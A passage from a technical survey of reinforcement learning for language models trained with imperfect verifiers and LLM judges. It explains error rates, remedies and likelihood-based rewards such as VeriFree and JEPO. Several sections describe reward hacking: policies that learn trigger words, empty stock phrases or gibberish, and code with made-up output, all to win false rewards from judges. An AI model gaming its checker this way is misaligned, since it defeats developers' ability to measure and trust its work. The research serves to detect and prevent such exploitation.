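With the model verifier, the six wrong attempts earn a total of about 2.0 on average, and the two right ones earn 1.7. More than half of the rewards therefore go to wrong answers, and the average reward of 0.46 is nearly twice the true accuracy of 0.25. The policy still learns in the right direction, because a right attempt is more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, but the signal is half as strong as it would be with a perfect verifier. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which rescales the signal again, so the scaling by $J$ is exact only for methods that subtract the average without dividing.

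According to Gupta and Joshi, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to predict that a policy will improve when $J$ is positive, drift aimlessly when it is zero and get worse when it is negative. Experiments on coding problems supported these predictions, although the type of error also mattered. At a $J$ of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

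Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30% of the questions, although $J$ was then 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

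A weaker signal also lowers accuracy when the number of training steps is fixed. Cai, Wang and colleagues trained each of four small policies twice, once with a rule-based checker and once with a language model as judge, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. All four averaged lower with the judge, by 1.2 to 11.5 points, as we would expect from the two values of $J$. But slower learning can't explain the result for one Llama policy, which averaged 12.6% before training, 15.9% after training with the rules and 8.7% after training with the judge. Training with the judge left it below its starting point, so some of the judge's errors were probably not random.

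### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. A checker that rejects "4.9 N·m" for "4.9 J" will reject it every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error *systematic* if it depends on the question or on the answer's content or form. A policy can learn to avoid wording that leads to a systematic false negative and to produce whatever leads to a systematic false positive, which then becomes an *exploitable error*. In the clinical example, a verifier that accepted "heart disease" for "myocardial infarction" would have such an error, because the policy could give that answer to every question about the heart and collect the reward without making a diagnosis. In either case the error rates change during training, so a $J$ measured beforehand soon goes out of date.

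To see what such errors do, Egashira and colleagues used sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can find the true answer, and added errors of their own design to a perfect checker. They trained two policies, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo3 (7 billion), for 500 steps with each kind of error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3 scored 20.6% and OLMo3 scored 16.2%.

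| Error added to the checker | Qwen3 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses half of all right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any response that contains a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
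| Rewards any response that contains a word tied to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The researchers distinguish three outcomes: *delay*, where the policy reaches about the same accuracy, but later; *plateau*, where it improves but stalls at a lower level; and *collapse*, where its accuracy falls. Random errors mostly caused delay, although OLMo3 was still well behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false negative also caused only delay, because the policies stopped using the formatting mark. Systematic false positives led to plateaus and collapse. The policies that plateaued may have learned less than the table suggests, since the untrained Qwen3 model scores 53.3% if it samples its answers less randomly.

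The group baseline explains how a false positive spreads. Suppose the judging model gives a reward of 1 to any response that contains a certain word. Other responses earn 1 only if their answers are right, so when some of them are wrong, the group's average reward is below 1 and responses with the word get a positive advantage. The model learns to use the word more often, until every response earns 1. The average is then also 1, so every advantage is zero, whether the answers are right or wrong. With the checker that rewarded near misses, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50, and training stalled.

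Whether the policy then plateaus or collapses depends on what it learns along with the word. Policies that learned the polite opening mostly went on to do correct arithmetic. Policies that learned the programming word also learned to write computer code they couldn't run and make up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

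Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each would have under a perfect checker. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than the others in their groups. The researchers then trained about 60 more OLMo3 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common from the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value usually disappeared before doing harm, while those with a positive value spread together with correct answers and led to a plateau.

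Two of these runs show that the starting error rate is a poor predictor of final accuracy. Both phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of responses before training and the second in 5.9%. The policy trained with the first phrase ended at an accuracy of 2%, even though $J$ began at roughly 0.85, only a little below the rule-based checker's value on MATH-500. The policy trained with the second phrase ended at 89%.

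Reducing the checker's error rate can lower the model's accuracy. The researchers took the checker that rewarded near misses and removed half of its false positives, so that it accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it. Accuracy ended lower than with the original checker, particularly for OLMo3. They think the policy learns to overestimate or underestimate when the errors are all on one side, whereas errors on both sides leave it roughly centred on the truth.

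At the other extreme, a checker that rejected almost 100% of right answers only delayed training. It gave a reward only if the answer was right and the response was not in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Accuracy began to rise once most responses got past the language rule.

A policy can exploit a checker's error only if it can find that error. A Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions never wrote the programming word that earned a false reward during training, so it learned as if the checker made no errors. When the word earned the false reward only half the time, the base models didn't pick up the habit of writing it either.

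The main pattern held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the experiments used planted errors in simple arithmetic, and a real verifier has many faults at once, most of which nobody has catalogued.

### A verifier that got worse with training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers with naturally occurring faults. They first measured the *recall* of three rule-based checkers, which is the share of right answers they accept, or one minus the false negative rate. The answers came from a strong reasoning model, and the researchers treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (kappa 0.93).

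When the rules accepted an answer to a mathematics question, the answer was correct at least 99% of the time. Recall was 92% to 95% on the easiest of four mathematics collections and 78% to 88% on the hardest. On the general-science questions that Ma and colleagues collected, recall was only 35% to 58%. Because these checkers make almost no false positives, their recall is roughly their $J$. A policy trained with them on general science therefore gets about half the correct signal or less. Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge. If so, a rule-based checker will reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

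Huang and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid. Math-verify, a rule-based checker, judges each answer first, and a language model then judges only the answers that Math-verify rejects. They compared three models for the second stage, each with 1.5 billion parameters: a general-purpose reasoning model, Ma and colleagues' verifier, and their own version of the general-purpose model, fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On the answers that Math-verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the general-purpose model's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, from 68% to 73%.

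They used each hybrid to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on two mathematics collections, DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1, and on Ma and colleagues' general-science questions. The first two columns give average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

| Second stage after the rules | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
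| Untrained policy | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| General-purpose model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Ma and colleagues' verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The fine-tuned model did better than the general-purpose model on the fixed test and worse in training. On DeepScaleR, the policy's reward suddenly rose after about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 1,000 of the policy's answers at each checkpoint, and by that measure accuracy was falling. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted these answers. In the general-science run, the reward moved away from GPT-4o's judgment after only about 200 steps. The table gives the best checkpoint of each run, so it understates how badly these runs ended.

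Ma and colleagues' verifier did well in all three columns, although it had ruined the policy in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the rules had already accepted most right answers here, so the policy had less to gain by fooling the verifier. The answers were also simpler than Aggarwal and colleagues' matrices and piecewise functions. The verifier itself was no harder to fool, and some of the 13 kinds of deceptive answer that Huang and colleagues tried on it succeeded more than 20% of the time. The general-purpose model was about as easy to fool, and the policy trained with it never exploited it either. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policies were too weak to find the faults. If so, a verifier that is safe with one policy may fail with a stronger one.

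### Rewards for saying nothing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a more extreme case when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single phrase eventually made up 94.26% of the policy's outputs.

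Su and colleagues used this model both to reward their policies and to grade their tests. Their policies improved under it, so collapse isn't inevitable, but the model still had the fault. Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave a range of judges ten replies without any content, some of them introductory phrases and some just punctuation or a blank. On Su and colleagues' multi-subject questions, the 72B judge accepted such replies 51.4% of the time on average. Llama3-70B accepted 66.2% and GPT-4o 10.4%, while OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 stayed below 1%. But o1 accepted one of the phrases for 10.8% of the questions in the NaturalReasoning collection. Ma and colleagues' verifier accepted a blank reply to 66.8% of the problems in MATH.

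Ordinary tests of agreement between judges don't reveal that a judge rewards content-free replies. The 72B judge and GPT-4o agreed closely in Su and colleagues' test, but that test used real attempts at the questions, and a policy rarely writes content-free replies until training has rewarded them.

Larger judges were often easier to fool than mid-sized ones. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts didn't reliably help and sometimes made matters worse. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially. That may explain an apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found that near-empty answers fooled the same 72B model only 0.4% of the time. Their prompt for general-purpose models contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense. But a verifier often needs the question to compare two answers, so leaving it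 out is likely to cause other errors.

### Remedies and their limits

Each remedy in the literature deals with only some errors. The table lists the main remedies and the errors researchers have tried them on.

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| A model rechecks answers that the rules refuse | Natural false negatives | Several studies |
| A more accurate verifier replaces the rules | Natural false negatives | Small gains |
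| The verifier gives its verdict without reasoning | Exploitable false positives | One run |
| The verifier trains on bad examples | Exploitable false positives | One pairing of policy and judge |
| The training procedure corrects for known error rates | Random errors, and errors tied to format | Several small policies |
| A faultless checker takes over on some steps | Planted false positives | Arithmetic only |

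Rechecking rejected answers is the most common approach. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were right. They trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck such answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The best hybrid in Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR runs gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. However, when Cai, Wang and colleagues had TinyV recheck rejected answers, the average fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points for three of their four policies and rose slightly for the fourth. Rechecking removes false negatives but can introduce false positives, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often their verifier accepts wrong answers.

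Replacing the rules with a much more accurate verifier may gain even less. On fixed sets of answers, xVerify, a family of models built only to compare answers, is far more accurate than math-verify. Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. The formula for the learning signal suggests why. If the rules make no false positives and already accept 94% of right answers, a perfect verifier would strengthen the signal by only about 6%. The policy also adapts to the rules. In the xVerify study, it learned to put its answer in the box that math-verify looks for, which removes some false negatives without any change to the checker. A better verifier should help more where the rules reject half of all right answers, and Huang and colleagues' general-science results suggest that it does.

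When no rule works, the judge has to be good enough. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with judges of different accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with 81% accuracy or less pushed the policy below its starting point, while judges with 92% or more improved it, so the threshold in that set-up lies somewhere in between. Random errors would not produce such a high threshold. If half of the test answers are right, 81% accuracy corresponds to a $J$ of 0.62, which should only slow learning down. The weaker judges' errors must have had some pattern that accuracy doesn't measure, so it would be risky to treat 92% as a safe level for other judges.

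If the errors are random and their rates are known, the training procedure can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two ways. The *backward correction* solves the formula for the expected reward for $r^*$:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With the model verifier's rates on MATH-500, an accepted answer gets a reward of $0.664/0.502 = 1.32$ and a refused one gets $-0.336/0.502 = -0.67$. The reward for a right answer then averages $0.838 \times 1.32 - 0.162 \times 0.67 \approx 1$, and the reward for a wrong one averages 0. These averages are correct, but the two possible rewards are now almost two points apart, which makes training less stable. The gap would widen as $J$ approached zero.

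The *forward correction* avoids that division and needs only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted answer by $\rho^-$ and that of each refused answer by $\rho^- - 1$. For the rule-based checker, these weights are +0.104 and −0.896. A right answer gets an average weight of zero, because the small positive weight when it is accepted is balanced by the large negative weight when it is refused. A wrong answer gets an average of $-J$. This is enough to improve the policy, because any probability that wrong answers lose must go to right ones. To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai, Wang and colleagues send a random sample of refused answers to TinyV.

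Neither correction works if GRPO normalizes the corrected rewards as usual. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's spread, which makes rewards of 1.32 and −0.67 equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues therefore skip the division in both methods, and in the forward method they also skip subtracting the average.

With the forward correction and a real rule-based checker, the four policies scored between 1.4 and 2.4 points higher than with the plain rules. The gain was larger in a test with artificial errors, where the checker rewarded 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered a small policy's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. It's hard to know how much of the gain comes from correcting the errors and how much from changing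 the algorithm. In another test, the forward method did about equally well whether Cai, Wang and colleagues set its assumed false negative rate to 10%, 20% or 30%. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

No one has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive, and the algebra suggests that both would probably fail. As the policy learns to trigger the error, $\rho^+$ approaches 1. The denominator of the backward correction then falls to zero or below, and the forward correction gives nearly every answer, right or wrong, the same small positive weight.

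If a model can exploit a verifier's errors, the verifier needs to change. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 examples from Su and colleagues' data for training a verifier, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences usually restate the task without solving it, so the researchers labelled them all as wrong. They added them to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned verifiers with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set. On the multi-subject questions, the new verifiers accepted at most 0.2% of the content-free replies. On NaturalReasoning, some of the replies still succeeded up to about 5% of the time. The training didn't make the smaller verifier too strict, since its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human judgments with a kappa of 0.90. But the researchers tested both verifiers only on fixed replies, so the results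 don't show whether a policy in training would find something else that works.

A later experiment, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, did include training. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained policies against a judge that answers yes or no. On MATH, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. They then searched for short strings that changed the judge's verdict and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, this reduced the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A fresh search still found strings that the improved judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Training on bad examples seems to make faults rarer and harder to find, but whether that is enough depends on how hard the policy searches.

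A verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first may be harder for the policy to exploit. Huang and colleagues tested one such verifier, xVerify, with the deceptive answers they had tried on the others, and no more than 1.1% fooled it in the six categories in their main results. They point out that a verifier that writes out its reasoning can be misled as it writes, for instance by an answer that opens with a statement that it is correct. They also used xVerify as the second stage of a hybrid verifier in one training run, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgment throughout. These results give some support to Su and colleagues' choice of a verifier that answers at once. Their 7B verifier accepted far fewer content-free replies than the 72B judge it had learned from, with an average of 0.1% on the multi-subject questions. The advantage may not extend to answers that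 take several lines of algebra to compare.

Finally, a faultless checker can replace the faulty one on some training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that with a faultless checker on every tenth step, the error delayed learning instead of making it plateau. The policy still triggered the error, and the faulty checker still accepted nearly everything. But when a checker accepts everything, the group baseline cancels its rewards, so the policy learned almost entirely from the faultless checker's steps and found ways to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Preventing collapse required a faultless checker on every second step. In medicine or law, people or a much stronger model would have to supply those verdicts, which would cost far more than running a program.

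## The probability of the reference answer as a reward

VeriFree, a method from Zhou and colleagues, replaces the verifier with the reference-likelihood reward, so the policy can't learn to trigger errors in another model's judgment.

### Swapping in the expert's answer

The policy reads a question, along with an instruction to reason step by step and put its final answer between two tags. It writes a response as usual. The training procedure keeps the trace, throws away the policy's answer and puts the reference answer in its place. The policy then processes the question, the trace and the reference answer as one text, and the procedure records the probability it gives to each token of the reference answer. If those tokens are $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$, the reward is their product:

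$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

In the clinical example, suppose "myocardial" and "infarction" are one token each. After the troponin trace, the policy might give "myocardial" a probability of 0.5, because it is equally likely to write "heart attack", and then give "infarction" 0.98. The reward is their product, 0.49. After the trace that ends with a diagnosis of an inflamed sac around the heart, "myocardial" might have a probability of 0.02, so the reward would be about 0.02.

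Scoring an answer this way takes much less computing time than writing one. A model needs a separate pass through the network for each token it writes, because each token depends on the ones before, but a single pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text. At each training step, Zhou and colleagues' policy wrote eight traces for each of 16 questions, with up to 3,000 tokens per response, while the reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. The policy can also stop as soon as it has finished reasoning, without writing an answer, because the reward depends only on the trace and the reference, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*.

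The reference answer has to be joined to the trace at a boundary between tokens. In VeriFree, the policy opens its answer with a tag, the word "answer" in angle brackets, and Zhou and colleagues cut the text between the final "r" and the closing bracket. Standard tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have no token that joins those two characters, so the cut always falls between tokens. A tokenizer may treat the bracket differently depending on what comes next, so if the cut came after the bracket, replacing the policy's answer with the reference could make training reinforce a sequence of tokens that the policy never wrote. In a trial with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters, cutting after the bracket made training less stable and lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues decided against marking the boundary with a new special token because the base model would never have seen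 it and might perform worse.

Other methods use a stock phrase to mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) ends the trace where a phrase such as "The answer is" begins, and penalises traces that reach a length limit first. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) penalises responses that lack the phrase and excludes them from the likelihood training.

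The later paper *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes keeping the policy's answer and basing the reward on how probable the reference answer becomes once the policy has given its own. For example, after writing "heart attack", the policy should assign a high probability to "myocardial infarction".

### Why the probability can replace a verdict

VeriFree's reward leads to the same training objective as a verdict of right or wrong, assuming that exactly one string counts as correct.

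Take a single trace $z$. With an ordinary string match, the policy goes on to sample an answer $y$, and earns 1 if $y$ is identical to $y^*$ and 0 if it isn't. The average reward over all the answers it might write is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first step expands the average into a sum over every possible answer, each weighted by its probability. Every term except the reference answer's is zero, so the sum equals the probability of the reference answer.

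Averaging both sides over the traces that the policy might write gives the full objective:

$$J_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] = J_{\text{VeriFree}}$$

A policy that maximises the probability of the reference answer also maximises the expected reward from sampling an answer and checking it. Sampling gives a noisy estimate of that probability, which can be computed directly from the policy.

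The equality holds when answers are matched as strings, but not when they are matched by meaning, because VeriFree's objective counts "heart attack" as a miss if the reference answer uses a different term. To fix this, the reward would have to sum the probabilities of all acceptable wordings. Tang and colleagues note that this generally takes too much computation, if the wordings can be listed at all.

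Even so, the policy learns more from each attempt with VeriFree than with a string match. It learned nothing from the string match on its two attempts at the clinical question. With the invented probabilities above, VeriFree gives the same two traces rewards of 0.49 and 0.02, so the policy learns to prefer the argument from troponin.

### The trace term and the answer term

The policy gradient in the first section relied on a reward that stays the same when the policy's weights change. A judge's verdict on a given answer does. VeriFree's reward is one of the policy's own probabilities, so a change in the weights changes the reward as well, and the gradient has to include that effect. Zhou and colleagues write the objective as a sum over traces and apply the product rule:

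$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \sum_z \Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\Big]$$

The gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With this substitution, and with $p$ as shorthand for $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$, the sum becomes an average over traces that the policy samples:

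$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{VeriFree}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

The *trace term*, on the left, is an ordinary policy gradient with $p$ as the reward. The *answer term*, on the right, makes the reference answer more probable after that trace. It is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, multiplied by $p$, so the policy learns most from traces that already make the reference answer likely. Neither term uses the expert's reasoning.

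The answer term also teaches the policy the expert's vocabulary. After the troponin trace, it raises the probability of "myocardial infarction" and probably lowers that of "heart attack".

### Less noise from the same traces

Suppose the policy writes four traces for one question, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one of them, 0.6 after another, then 0.1 and 0.0. With Zhou and colleagues' leave-one-out baseline, each trace's advantage is

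$$A_i = p_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

The trace at 0.6 has an advantage of 0.267, because the other three average 0.333. The table compares these advantages with what the same traces would get if the policy sampled one answer after each trace and a string match checked it. The last two columns show the two most common sampling outcomes, which together make up about 81% of draws.

| Probability of the reference answer | Advantage with VeriFree | Two best traces answer correctly (49% of draws) | Only the best trace answers correctly (32%) |
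|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.667 | +0.667 | +1.000 |
| 0.6 | +0.267 | +0.667 | −0.333 |
| 0.1 | −0.400 | −0.667 | −0.333 |
| 0.0 | −0.533 | −0.667 | −0.333 |

Over many draws, the sampled advantages would average out to VeriFree's, but in any one draw they can be far off. The trace at 0.6 leads to a wrong answer 40% of the time, and its advantage is then zero or negative, even though it is one of the better traces in the group. Its sampled reward has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, or a standard deviation of 0.49, which is nearly twice its advantage under VeriFree. VeriFree's reward for that trace is 0.6 every time. Sampling also scores the two weaker traces the same in both columns, while VeriFree scores the one at 0.1 higher than the one at 0.0.

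Zhou and colleagues prove that this advantage carries over to the gradient. Let $g$ be the sum of the two directions, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$. For a given trace, the method that samples an answer moves the weights by $g$ with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves them alone. VeriFree always moves them by the average of those two outcomes, $p\,g$. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the sampling method in two:

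$$\text{Var}(\text{sampled}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,p(1-p)\,\lVert g \rVert^2\,\big] + \text{Var}_z(p\,g)$$

The last part is VeriFree's own variance, which comes from the choice of traces. The other part comes from the choice of answers and can't be negative, so VeriFree's gradient is never the noisier of the two. VeriFree computes the average over answers exactly instead of sampling it, which statisticians call Rao-Blackwellization. Zhou and colleagues' proof covers a single trace without a baseline. Tang and colleagues, who mainly study a different reward, prove the same result for a group of traces with leave-one-out baselines.

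Neither proof shows how large the reduction is. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5 and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A trace that ends with "so there are 6 apples in total" nearly determines the answer, so on problems like that there may be little variance to remove. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned in fewer steps with VeriFree than with Ma and colleagues' verifier and finished slightly ahead. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance. They may be right, but the reward in the verifier run also gave credit for reworded answers and deducted points for format and length, so variance wasn't the only difference between the runs.

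The baseline belongs only in the trace term. Subtracting it there doesn't bias the gradient, because the policy sampled the trace, and a constant added to the reward of sampled text averages out to nothing. The reference answer is fixed text that the policy didn't sample. If the procedure subtracted the baseline there too, it would train the policy to avoid the correct answer after every below-average trace. VeriFree therefore keeps $p_i$ as the weight in the answer term:

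$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{VeriFree}} \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x) + p_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)\Big]$$

In the example, the trace with a reward of 0.1 has an advantage of −0.4, so it becomes less probable. The policy still learns slightly, with a weight of 0.1, to give the reference answer if it does reason that way. Removing the baseline lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than three points.

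### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Two other methods, LaTRO and JEPO, use nearly the same procedure but derive it from statistics. The training data contain questions and answers, but not the reasoning that this particular policy would use to get from the question to the answer. Statisticians call an unobserved step like this a *latent variable*.

In 2022, a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) had a model write its own reasoning and then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2023, Hoffman, Phan and others published TRICE, which explicitly treated the reasoning as a latent variable and tried to sample reasoning traces that fit the known answer. Both methods checked answers to decide which traces to keep, whereas LaTRO and JEPO use the probability of the reference answer. Chen and colleagues, who developed LaTRO, first checked that reasoning affects this probability.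 In three language models, the correct answers to grade-school word problems were far more probable after a chain of thought than directly after the question.

The probability of the reference answer given only the question is an average over all the traces the policy might write in between:

$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

This is VeriFree's objective again. Tang and colleagues start instead from its logarithm, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises. For a single question, the same policy is best under both objectives, but training differs when the probabilities are tiny. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that VeriFree learns almost nothing if the policy starts with a near-zero chance of giving the reference answer, because both terms of its gradient are then close to zero.

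The logarithm also biases the gradient estimate. The gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}_z[p]$ is the gradient of the average divided by the average itself, and the procedure must estimate both from only a few traces. Dividing by a noisy estimate gives a result that is wrong on average as well as noisy.

Tang and colleagues get around this with *Jensen's inequality*. The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.69, while the two logarithms average −1.20. Applied to traces, the inequality gives

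$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is a plain average, so its gradient is easy to estimate from samples. It is also a lower bound on the left-hand side, and JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization) maximises this bound.

The two sides are equal only if every trace gives the reference answer the same probability, and a single poor trace can make the gap between them large. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this example puts the weakest of the four traces at 0.001 instead of 0.0. The logarithm of the average is then −0.92, but the average of the logarithms is −2.46. The poor trace also distorts the advantages, because it lowers the baseline so much that the trace at 0.1 gets a positive advantage of about 0.21, compared with −0.4 under VeriFree.

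Averaging several traces before taking the logarithm reduces the gap. This is JEPO's *multi-sample bound*:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_n}\Big[\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)\Big)\Big]$$

With $n = 1$ it is the simple bound above. It gets tighter as $n$ grows and approaches the true logarithm, and Tang and colleagues mostly use $n = 4$. The reward now belongs to the whole group, so a trace's advantage is the difference it makes to the group's result:

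$$A_i = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} p_j\Big) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j\Big)$$

For the original four traces, the advantages are +0.54, +0.18, −0.22 and −0.29, with the same signs and order as VeriFree's. On the MATH collection, with Llama models, the multi-sample bound did better than the simple one, and on test problems it did about as well as a reward from Sympy, a program for symbolic algebra. Tang and colleagues intended JEPO mainly for data that no program can check, such as long proofs, where they report an improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

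LaTRO, the older of the two, uses the simple bound with a penalty:

$$J_{\text{LaTRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and it discourages the policy from writing traces that were improbable under the original model. With $\beta = 1$ the formula is a lower bound on the logarithm of the reference answer's probability when the original model writes the trace and the trained model writes the answer. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 or 0.25, which weakens the theoretical justification. In their LaTRO algorithm, the policy being trained writes the traces and the frozen model affects only the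 penalty, although Zhou and colleagues describe LaTRO as sampling its traces from the frozen model. Tang and colleagues show that JEPO's simple bound with the same penalty on the trace gives the same objective as LaTRO, so the two methods differ mainly in JEPO's multi-sample bound.

Chen and colleagues trained three small open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and compared supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions with LaTRO, which used only the final answers. LaTRO raised accuracy by an average of 12.5 points over the untrained models and 9.6 points over supervised fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that the models already answered well, the gain over the untrained models was only about one point. Chen and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run by its test score, which inflates the results of all the trained models. They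 also didn't compare LaTRO with a reward for correct answers, which a program could easily have provided for GSM8K. The results therefore favour training on final answers over training on written solutions, but they don't show that the likelihood of the reference answer is a better reward than a simple check of whether the model's answer is correct.

### Writing "6" after reasoning to 7

Without baselines, and with JEPO in its simple form, the three gradients are:

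$$\begin{aligned}
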